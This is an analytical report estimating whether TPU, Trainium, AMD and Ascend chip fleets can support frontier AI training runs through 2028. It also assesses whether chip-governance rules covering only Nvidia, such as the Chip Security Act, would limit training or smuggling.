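TorchTPU does not remove the need for tuning. Ibarra and colleagues report that engineers spent hundreds of hours getting one open model, Qwen3.5-397B, to run inference well on Ironwood, with much of that time spent on details specific to the chip. One change merged two small data exchanges into one. In tests on another model, DeepSeek-V3, this saved about 80 microseconds per layer, or 4.6 milliseconds per pass across the 58 affected layers. Another change moved some communication to a separate part of the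 chip and raised throughput by 4% to 14% in one set of tests. Ibarra and colleagues expect most existing TPU kernels to carry over to TorchTPU, though some will need slight changes.

Training also requires efficient kernels for calculating gradients, a way to recover from failures, and software that coordinates many pods. In late 2025, SemiAnalysis considered the multi-pod software a critical gap for outsiders, because Google had not released the source code of its TPU compiler or of MegaScaler, the software it uses to coordinate pods. Google's own teams also had good internal tools that customers lacked.

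Even a company that knows the chips well can have problems with them. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that a hidden bug in the TPU compiler had made some Claude models occasionally produce the wrong words. Anthropic serves Claude on all three platforms and has to optimize and check it separately on each. It was able to adopt TPUs partly because it employs former Google compiler experts. OpenAI seems to be building a similar team, since Shan and colleagues list it as a TPU customer and link to its job advertisement for TPU compiler engineers.

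The work is expensive, but less so than a frontier run. If a move takes 200 engineers a full year at $1 million each, a deliberately high guess, it costs $200 million, or about 40% of what Epoch AI estimates the Grok 4 run cost. The developer would not have to pay most of that again for the next run. The delay may matter more than the money, because a developer that falls a year behind is no longer at the frontier. Google and Anthropic have already done this work for TPUs, and Anthropic has also done it for Trainium.

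### What a missing example proves

Nobody has trained a frontier model wholly on AMD chips. This may be because the chips aren't good enough, or because nobody had a reason to try. Meta and Microsoft, the largest buyers of AMD chips, also own many Nvidia chips and already have software that works on them, so they would have had little to gain from moving a frontier run to AMD.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose we begin with even odds that AMD's chips can handle a frontier run, and think that if they can, there was only a 10% chance that someone would have done one publicly by now. After seeing no example, the probability that they can is

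(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%.

The lack of an example has hardly changed the odds. Chinese developers had much stronger reasons to try Ascend, because Nvidia's chips were scarce in China. If the 10% becomes 50% for Ascend, the same calculation gives 33%. That 50% would be higher if a single company had clearly had enough Ascend chips for a frontier run. DeepSeek's failed attempt is further evidence of a technical problem, although it happened in 2025 and Huawei has had time to fix some of the causes.

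No developer has disclosed training a leading model on Trainium alone, but Anthropic could have done so without announcing it. It has the chips and the software, and it has trained models on Trainium before.

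## Will these fleets keep up with the runs of 2027 and 2028?

The thresholds so far come from runs that developers have already done or could do in 2026. Later runs will be larger, and a fleet that is big enough now could become too small if runs grow faster than it does. The table compares Epoch AI's growth rates, mainly from *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
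|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | 5 months |
| Largest single site, since August 2024 | 3.3× (2.3× to 5.1×) | 7 months |
| World's stock of AI compute, past year | 2.6× | 9 months |
| AI compute sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

An older Epoch AI estimate put growth in the world's chip stock at 3.3-fold a year, so the estimated gap between runs and chips has widened. If the largest runs really grew twice as fast as the stock, the share of the world's chips they need would double every year.

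### Why runs cannot outgrow the stock for long

Measured as a 90-day run, Grok 4's training needed about 0.8% of the 20 million H100e sold through 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in seven years. But a developer would run out of its own chips much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI were willing to put a third of its chips into one run, that run could use 3% to 5% of the world total, a share that annual doubling would reach in two to three years.

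Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs. Training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, so the computing power in use at any moment has had to grow only about 3.6-fold a year for total FLOP to grow fivefold. Once runs reach the nine-month limit, Epoch AI expects that either growth will slow or runs will use more chips.

Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20%, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as total production. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

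### Runs have already fallen below the trend

By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 (February 2025) took 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4 (March 2023), which is growth of almost exactly fivefold a year. If that pace had continued, the largest run in September 2026 would have taken about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, the largest with a public estimate, took about 9 × 10^26, roughly twice as much as Grok 3, so growth since Grok 3 has been about 1.5-fold a year.

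Using Nesov's cautious figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026 instead raises the rate only to 1.9-fold. GPT-5 was an early sign of the change. Transformer notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models.

The fivefold rate is an average since 2020, so it is slow to reflect a change in the last two years. A company may also have done a larger run without disclosing it, but that run would have to be more than six times the size of GPT-6 Astra's to be on trend.

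On the public evidence, the fleets grew faster than the known frontier training runs over the first nine months of 2026. The estimates in the earlier sections imply annualized growth of about 2.7-fold for TPUs, 2.3-fold for Trainium and 2.1-fold for AMD's Instinct chips.

### A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP

Developers may still return to the old trend, because they are acquiring enough chips to do so. Nesov projects a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2027 model and 2 × 10^28 for a 2028 model. The 2028 figure assumes that a leading developer has about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2027 and uses 3 of them for three months of pretraining in 8-bit arithmetic.

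The yardstick converts 2 × 10^28 FLOP into

2 × 10^28 / 3.08 × 10^21 = 6.5 million H100e,

or 3.25 million in 8-bit arithmetic. The 2027 run would need 1.9 million, or about 1 million in 8-bit. The table shows how long each run would take in 16-bit arithmetic if the operator used every chip. In 8-bit, the times would be half as long.

| Fleet or site | H100e | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | Status |
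|---|---|---|---|---|
| All TPUs, September 2026 | 7.7 million | 23 days | 76 days | Delivered |
| Anthropic's TPUs for 2027 (5 gigawatts) | 7.0 million | 25 days | 84 days | Announced |
| Fort Wayne, June 2028 | 2.9 million | 60 days | 199 days | Under construction, chips unconfirmed |
| Three Trainium campuses, March 2028 | 2.9 million | 61 days | 203 days | Partly running |
| New Carlisle, March 2028 | 1.75 million | 101 days | 335 days | Partly running |
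| New Carlisle, October 2026 | 0.82 million | 215 days | 715 days | Running |
| One gigawatt of AMD chips | 1.2 million | 142 days | 472 days | Announced |

Even the 8-bit version would take about 1.4 million Ironwoods. In Google's simulations, synchronous training on 1.2 million chips made useful progress only 58% of the time, so a run of this size would probably need independent groups of chips or a longer schedule. A developer using Nvidia's Blackwells would need nearly as many chips and have the same problem.

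### TPUs for Google and for Anthropic

On paper, all the TPUs delivered by September 2026 would be enough for the 2028 run. But they have several owners and users, and many are older chips, so the answer depends on what Google and Anthropic will each have in 2027.

Broadcom expects its AI revenue to reach about $115 billion in fiscal 2027, according to CRN. That averages $28.75 billion a quarter, 1.7 times its AI revenue in the quarter that ended in August 2026. If TPU shipments grow in proportion from 2 million H100e a quarter, Broadcom would ship about 14 million H100e during the year.

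Much of that will go to Anthropic. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported a commitment of roughly 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027. By September, Broadcom was planning 5 gigawatts for 2027 alone, and perhaps 10 more in 2028.

The Lake Mariner site, where Anthropic uses TPUs, provides a ratio for converting gigawatts into H100e. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists 125,600 Ironwoods there at the end of October, equal to 293,000 H100e, with 210 MW of IT power. At that ratio, a gigawatt powers about 1.4 million H100e, so the original 3.5 gigawatts would power 4.9 million and the current plan for 2027 would power 7 million.

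Newer chips should do more arithmetic per watt, which would raise these figures. But the chip planned for 2027 is the TPU 8i, which Google designed for inference. If it reached only 25% utilization in training, the 2028 run would take 134 days instead of 84 on all 5 gigawatts.

Anthropic's 7 million H100e would leave Google about 7 million H100e of the year's TPUs. With the 5.4 million or more it already had, Google would have about 12 million by autumn 2027. If three quarters of those are running and DeepMind still has 46% of the running chips, DeepMind would have about 4.1 million H100e. The 2028 run would take about 140 days in 16-bit arithmetic on all of DeepMind's TPUs. If half of them were serving users, it would take more than nine months in 16-bit, or about 140 days in 8-bit.

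Google could therefore keep up, but with far less compute to spare than in 2025, when a run of Grok 4's size needed only 28% of DeepMind's research compute. Google would have to use 8-bit arithmetic, take chips from other work, or accept a long run.

Plans for Google's largest sites don't show whether its TPU fleet will keep up. Epoch AI's *Google Fort Wayne* (2026) projects 2.9 million H100e at an Indiana campus by June 2028, but does not identify the chips. None of the campus's AI buildings was running in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* (2026) projects 816,000 H100e at a smaller Iowa site by May 2027, and the chips there are also unknown. A third site, in Texas, should reach 2 million H100e in late 2027, but will probably use Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026). A rule covering Nvidia chips would apply to that site, though Google could run inference there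 and free TPUs elsewhere for training.

### Trainium and AMD

New Carlisle should roughly double to 1.75 million H100e in March 2028, when Epoch AI expects another 14 buildings to be running. The 2028 run would still take 335 days there in 16-bit arithmetic, about two months over the nine-month limit, but it would fit within the limit in 8-bit, at 168 days.

The date is uncertain because Epoch AI bases it on foundations visible in May 2026, but its notes on a June 3 image describe the same ground as bare. If construction started later than Epoch AI assumes, the buildings may be late.

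Two other Trainium campuses would add to New Carlisle's capacity. Epoch AI projects that Ridgeland will have about 630,000 H100e by September 2027, and Madison was due to have 510,000 a year earlier. Together, the three campuses would have 2.9 million H100e, enough to complete the 2028 run in about 100 days using 8-bit arithmetic. Anthropic would need most of its Trainium chips for the run, but it could serve users with its TPUs.

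AMD's position depends almost entirely on future deliveries. The company has announced agreements for up to 6 gigawatts each with OpenAI and Meta. If AMD's chips matched the 1.24 H100e per kilowatt of OpenAI's Nvidia-based site in Abilene, 6 gigawatts would provide 7.4 million H100e, enough to finish the 2028 run in 79 days. The first gigawatt alone would take more than 15 months. The agreements cover several years of deliveries, so neither buyer is sure to have enough by 2028.

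OpenAI will also have its own chip, Jalapeno, which Broadcom began shipping in summer 2026. CRN reports plans for 1.3 gigawatts in 2027. Broadcom has compared Jalapeno with Nvidia's chips only on inference, which is weak evidence of how well it would train a model.

### How firm the announcements are

Some of this capacity is much more certain than the rest. Epoch AI counts Lake Mariner's Ironwoods as running, and Broadcom has closed $35 billion of financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt. Tan says he is confident of shipping $350 billion of AI chips over two years, but memory shortages and unfinished buildings could keep customers from deploying all 30 planned gigawatts in that time.

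Forecasts for individual sites also change a lot. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids, a site probably meant for Meta, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.25 million. It raised its projection of Fort Wayne's capacity in early 2028 from 1.4 million to 2.1 million.

Nvidia's customers face delays as well. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest site it projects for early 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100e and take more than five months to complete the 2028 run in 16-bit arithmetic. Late deliveries would therefore shrink both the fleets and the frontier run.

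### Two meanings of "frontier"

Testing a fleet against a projected frontier run is partly circular, because the richest developers set the size of that run according to the chips they can get. Nesov projects the run in a similar way, starting from 10 gigawatts and assigning 3 of them to it. Broadcom's planned deliveries to Anthropic through 2027 would supply 6 gigawatts. If those TPUs never arrived, Anthropic would plan a smaller run.

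The circularity would matter most if a rule succeeded in stopping developers from doing very large runs on Nvidia chips. The largest run anywhere would then be whatever the best-equipped company could do on other chips, and that run would be the new frontier. Some uncovered fleet would always be large enough in this relative sense, so it would be more informative to ask how far the frontier had fallen.

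For example, if developers would have reached 2 × 10^28 FLOP on Nvidia chips but Google could manage only 6 × 10^27 on TPUs, the largest run would shrink by a factor of 3.3. That is a delay of about nine months if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, or almost three years if they grow 1.5-fold a year, as they have since Grok 3. Google might also choose a smaller run than its TPUs could support, because it would have less competition.

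The answer is different if "frontier" means a *fixed* level of danger, such as the compute at which models could first cause some particular kind of harm. Any fleet that keeps growing will eventually pass it. No known training run reached 10^26 FLOP until Grok 3, and Lake Mariner's TPUs could now do a run of that size in ten days.

Better algorithms bring the date forward, because they let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the compute needed to about a third each year, with a range from a half to a sixth. If a fleet of F H100e grows by a factor g a year, and algorithms improve by a factor a, it reaches a level that now requires N H100e after

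t = ln(N / F) / ln(g × a) years.

A danger level of 10^28 FLOP now requires 3.25 million H100e. A fleet of 500,000 H100e that grows 2.5-fold a year would reach that level in two years if algorithms don't improve, or in 11 months if they improve threefold a year. Across Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, it would take 8 to 14 months.

A fleet too small to keep up with the frontier can still be large enough to train a model as good as Grok 4. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will grow to 141,000 H100e. At that size, the 2 × 10^28 FLOP run would take more than 11 years, but a run of Grok 4's size would take 104 days. With two years of algorithmic progress at the same threefold annual rate, the site could train a model as good as Grok 4 in less than two weeks.

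## Would rules for Nvidia chips alone fail to limit training?

Google, Amazon and their customers have enough non-Nvidia chips for a frontier run, but a rule covering only Nvidia chips could still be useful. It might target smugglers, who would struggle to get TPUs, or other laws might bind the few companies that own the non-Nvidia fleets. Whether the rule would fail therefore depends on what it requires and whom it is meant to stop.

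No paper on hardware governance seems to have compared the uncovered fleets with frontier runs numerically. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, includes something close to this comparison. One clause would let the Commerce Department waive the bill's requirements if, among other conditions, foreign companies were making enough chips outside the rule. Before granting a waiver, the department would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis. But the clause is mainly about whether American chipmakers can compete, and it does not mention training runs.

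### How the law defines a covered chip

In June 2026, Representative Huizenga proposed adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). This version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that companies export to or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted the product to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

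The definition of a covered product does not name any company. It includes data center chips in export category 3A090, computers in category 4A090, products in some related categories, and anything functionally equivalent. It leaves out ordinary processors and network switches.

Whether a chip falls in category 3A090 depends on its performance. Under the test the Commerce Department set in October 2023, a chip qualifies if its *total processing performance* is at least 4,800. This is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100's total is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so any chip above about 0.3 H100e qualifies.

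| Chip | H100e | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 0.20 | 3,200 |
| TPU v5p | 0.46 | 7,300 |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 14,700 |
| Ironwood | 2.33 | 36,900 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 10,400 |
| Trainium3 | 1.27 | 20,100 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 20,900 |

Only v5e fails the first test, and it makes up little of the fleet. It may still qualify under a second test, which covers slower chips with high performance per unit of area.

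New designers can't easily avoid the 3A090 category either. The Commerce Department presumes that certain advanced chips belong in it if the department has not approved their designers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, left manufacturers fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A law with this definition would therefore cover TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's chips. But the Chip Security Act would do little to limit training on any of them, so a limit on the size of training runs would need a different law. The act would not apply to chips inside the United States, where all five of the largest known AI data centers are. It also concerns a chip's location rather than what it computes. Huizenga's version does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or any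 other mechanism that could hinder how a chip works.

The bill has a good chance of passing. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The head of one advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text, which may differ from Huizenga's.

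### Why Nvidia's chips may still be the only ones with the feature

The Chip Security Act would cover every chip designer, but it could still lead to governance features on only one designer's chips, because companies could comply in several ways. One is a *ping*, in which a trusted server sends a request to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through fiber at a known speed, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. Other options are regular inspections and written statements from a US company that all its chips are accounted for.

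The last option suits Google and Amazon. A company making such a statement has to show that it keeps continuous, secure control of its chips, including during repair and disposal. Google and Amazon run most of their chips in their own data centers, so they could probably comply for their overseas sites without adding anything to their TPU or Trainium chips. Nvidia sells to many companies it does not control, so a technical check is more useful for its chips.

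Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can verify a GPU's location. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips to use it. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. If the number is about 100,000 and all of them are Blackwells, they equal 250,000 H100e, or 1% of Nvidia's estimated 26 million. Coverage today is therefore far below the 65% that a rule for Nvidia alone could reach.

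Technical difficulty is probably not the main obstacle. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm the account.

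The timetable is also slow. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 extended the deadline for basic mechanisms from 180 days in the May 2025 original to one year. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a rule that depended on new hardware would still not cover 38% of the stock a year after it began, because those chips would predate it.

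### Adding Google, Amazon and AMD

Suppose Congress did pass a law to limit training, and it required a governance feature in every chip from a list of designers, wherever the chip was. The table starts with Nvidia alone and adds one designer at a time, using estimates for the end of September 2026. These estimates are based on Epoch AI's shipment data, which cover only the five largest designers, and on a projected world stock of 40 million H100e.

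| Designers covered | Coverage | Uncovered (H100e) | Largest uncovered operator fleet | Multiple of main threshold | Multiple of cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65% | 14 million | Google's TPUs, 5.4 million | 33 | 13 |
| + Google | 84% | 6.3 million | Amazon's Trainium, 1.7 million | 10 | 4 |
| + Amazon | 88% | 4.6 million | Meta's AMD chips, 0.8 million | 5 | 1.9 |
| + AMD | 94% | 2.4 million | One company's Ascend chips, size unknown | At most 7 | At most 2.6 |

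The figure for Google is probably low because it assumes that Anthropic bought all of its million Ironwoods. If the rules covered only Nvidia chips, Anthropic would be a second large operator of uncovered chips, with up to 2.3 million H100e of Ironwoods and perhaps 1.0 to 1.5 million H100e of Trainium.

Adding Google would raise coverage by 19 percentage points and cut the largest uncovered fleet by about two thirds. Adding Amazon would raise coverage by only 4 points but cut the largest uncovered fleet in half. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a rule limits training, and the size of the largest uncovered operator fleet is a better one.

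By the coverage formula, a rule would have to cover 99.6% of the stock to guarantee that the remainder was too small for a run of Grok 4's size, or 98.9% for the cautious threshold. Every step in the table falls well short of both figures, but after the third step no single company could use all the uncovered chips.

Meta also has less than its full 0.8 million H100e available for training, because some of the chips are not running or do other work. Based on the shares estimated for the end of 2025, Meta's frontier AI division has about 310,000 H100e, which is enough for a run of Grok 4's size in 90 days but below the cautious threshold. A rule that covered Nvidia, Google and Amazon would therefore come close to limiting every US developer, at 88% coverage.

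With AMD added, no US company has a documented fleet large enough. The main exception abroad would be Huawei's Ascend chips, which total about 1.1 million H100e. A single Chinese company would need 15% of them for a run the size of Grok 4's, or 38% to reach the cautious threshold. US law can't require a feature in chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

A list of designers would also go out of date. If OpenAI's Jalapeno chip delivers as much computing power per watt as the Nvidia chips at OpenAI's Abilene site, the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeno planned for 2027 would equal about 1.6 million H100e, nearly as much as all of Amazon's Trainium today. A regulator using a list would have to add OpenAI within a year, but a definition based on performance would cover Jalapeno from the start.

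### Regulating the owners directly

Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and perhaps Microsoft are the only US companies likely to have enough non-Nvidia chips for a frontier run. A government could regulate these companies without changing the chips, by requiring them to report large training runs, open their data centers to inspectors, or get permission before starting a run above a certain size. Lawmakers already accept this kind of substitute in efforts to stop chip smuggling, since the Chip Security Act allows inspections and company statements instead of a location ping from the chip.

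Data centers of this size are also hard to hide. At the Lake Mariner site's ratio of computing power to electricity, 163,000 H100e of Ironwood chips need about 117 MW, and the same computing power from Trainium2 chips needs about twice that. Outsiders already track such sites from satellite images, and a regulator could get much better information by asking the owner and the power company.

But it is harder to find out what the chips are doing. A satellite image wouldn't show Anthropic switching its Trainium chips from inference to training in the evening, and an inspector might not see it without access to the company's software. Company records could reveal a run of Grok 4's size, and so could employees, since many would know about it. A regulator would still have to rely more on the company's honesty than if the chips themselves produced a trustworthy record.

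Inspections also have to be unpredictable. Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, which might let a company move chips before the inspectors arrive. A company could hide a training run without moving chips by pausing the run, switching the chips to inference, and resuming when the inspectors left. Frequent short visits would discourage this, because each one would interrupt the work of tens of thousands of chips.

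How much this matters depends on who needs convincing. For an ordinary domestic law, reporting and inspection may be enough, because the government can fine a company that lies or prosecute its managers. Banks and drug companies follow such rules without special features in their equipment. The uncovered fleets are a manageable gap here if the government passes the second set of rules.

An international agreement is a harder case. Suppose the US and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP. China would want to know that Google was complying, and it might not trust reports from Google or the US government. A check that covered only Nvidia chips would leave out 7.7 million H100e of TPUs. The US would have the same problem with China's Ascend chips. Both countries would need evidence about every large fleet, either from the chips or from inspectors they both trusted.

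Even a record of where chips are would help with this. Huizenga's version would let the Commerce Department keep a list of the location and current user of every covered chip that American companies export. Rehman argues that the department should have to keep it, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. But the list would leave out chips in the US, including those at New Carlisle and most of the other sites China would want to check.

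### Smugglers and foreign developers

The objection is much weaker for the many proposed chip features that are aimed at stopping smuggling to China. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Exporting TPUs or Trainium chips to China without a license is also already illegal, because they meet the same performance test. A tracking rule for Nvidia alone would not change that, though officials would be less likely to notice if someone smuggled another company's chips.

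The table shows how many chips a smuggler would have to divert to reach the main threshold, and what share of a quarter's shipments that would be. The Nvidia figure assumes the company kept its 65% share of world shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The Amazon figure assumes 1.1 million Trainium chips a year.

| Designer | Shipments in a quarter (H100e) | Chips needed for 163,000 H100e | Share of the quarter |
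|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 65,000 Blackwells | 3% |
| Google | 2 million | 70,000 Ironwoods | 8% |
| AMD | 265,000–400,000 | 64,000 MI355Xs | 41–62% |
| Amazon | 180,000–350,000 | 128,000 Trainium3s or 247,000 Trainium2s | 47–90% |

A smuggler could divert 3% of Nvidia's shipments through many small buyers without attracting much attention. Diverting half of AMD's would be very conspicuous, since a few large companies buy most of its chips. Spreading the purchases over a year would still require 10% to 15% of AMD's output.

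The share for TPUs is smaller, but TPUs are harder to get and use. Amazon doesn't sell Trainium, and Google sells TPU systems to only a few large customers. A buyer of stolen Ironwood TPUs would also need optical switches and software to coordinate pods. Nvidia's chips work with software that thousands of engineers already know. A rule for Nvidia alone would therefore cover the chips that are easiest to smuggle and most useful once smuggled.

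If the rule worked, smugglers would probably turn to AMD. It would therefore make sense to add AMD's chips to an anti-smuggling rule before Google's or Amazon's, even though AMD's fleet is less than a third the size of Google's TPU fleet. A limit on all developers should add Google's chips first.

A foreign developer can rent chips instead of owning them. A Chinese company could rent TPUs or Nvidia GPUs in a Malaysian data center, and a location check would find every chip where it should be. Adding the check to TPUs wouldn't help in this case, because it shows where chips are but not who is using them.

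The Commerce Department's new rule restricts renting based on who the customer is. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The department's export control bureau says the aim is to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule applies to a class of chips regardless of designer, so it should cover TPUs as well.

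The rule also requires licenses for sending such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction. Google and Amazon could therefore keep sending their own chips to data centers in those countries. The rule's effectiveness would then depend on whether the two companies know who their customers are.

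A frontier run would be difficult to rent in secret. At the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, renting 163,000 H100e for 90 days would cost about $1.6 billion, which would make the customer one of the largest in the business. A front company could divide the order among several clouds, but the chips would then have to work together over slower links. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo may eventually make that practical for a frontier run.

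Developers in countries that face no such restrictions could rent TPUs openly. A limit on training that applied only to Nvidia chips would not stop a European company, for example, any more than it would stop Google. The main obstacle would be the price.

### Fewer developers and fewer experiments

A rule for Nvidia chips alone may prevent some frontier runs even if it doesn't stop them all. Five US companies could plausibly do a frontier run today: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX, which develops Grok. OpenAI and SpaceX rely mainly on Nvidia chips. If Nvidia chips could no longer do large training runs, only Google and Anthropic would have plenty of other chips, and Meta would have barely enough.

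The value of going from five developers to three depends on the danger. Suppose that each developer had a 5% chance per year of training a model that caused a disaster, and that these chances were independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be

1 − 0.95^5 = 23% with five developers, and 1 − 0.95^3 = 14% with three.

The rule would then remove over a third of the risk, so it would be far from a failure. The benefit would be larger if the three remaining developers were more careful than the two that dropped out, and smaller if all developers tended to make the same mistakes, because one would then be almost as dangerous as five. There would be no benefit if the aim were to prevent anyone from training a model above a certain size.

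Less competition might also slow Google and Anthropic. Without OpenAI and SpaceX as rivals, they would be under less pressure to train the largest possible model as soon as possible. But this effect is hard to predict, and a company with fewer rivals would also have more money and customers.

The rule could also reduce experiments if it limited all large uses of Nvidia chips, not just final training runs. By the earlier estimate, a research program built around one Grok 4-sized run a year needs about 420,000 H100e. DeepMind and Anthropic probably have that much non-Nvidia computing power, even after setting aside what they use to serve users. Meta's AI division has about 310,000 H100e of AMD chips, which is less than the program would need.

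But a rule that restricted only very large training runs would not affect smaller experiments on Nvidia chips. It would therefore disrupt ordinary research far less than a broader rule would, and it would also slow a determined developer less.

The benefits of rules for Nvidia chips alone would also shrink as developers switched to other chips. Broadcom now ships enough TPUs in one quarter for twelve simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size. OpenAI is already a TPU customer, and if moving its training software took about a year, a restriction on Nvidia chips would mainly delay OpenAI rather than stop it. The delay could be longer because Google would decide how many TPUs to sell or rent to a competitor.

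A restriction on Nvidia alone would itself encourage this change. Developers would pay more for chips without the feature, so Google, Amazon and AMD would have a reason to make more of them. The rule's coverage would fall with Nvidia's share. The shift would take time because chip factories have limited capacity, but some of the capacity Nvidia no longer needed could go to its competitors. A regulator could start with Nvidia and still avoid most of this shift by announcing in advance when the same requirement would apply to every chip above the performance threshold.
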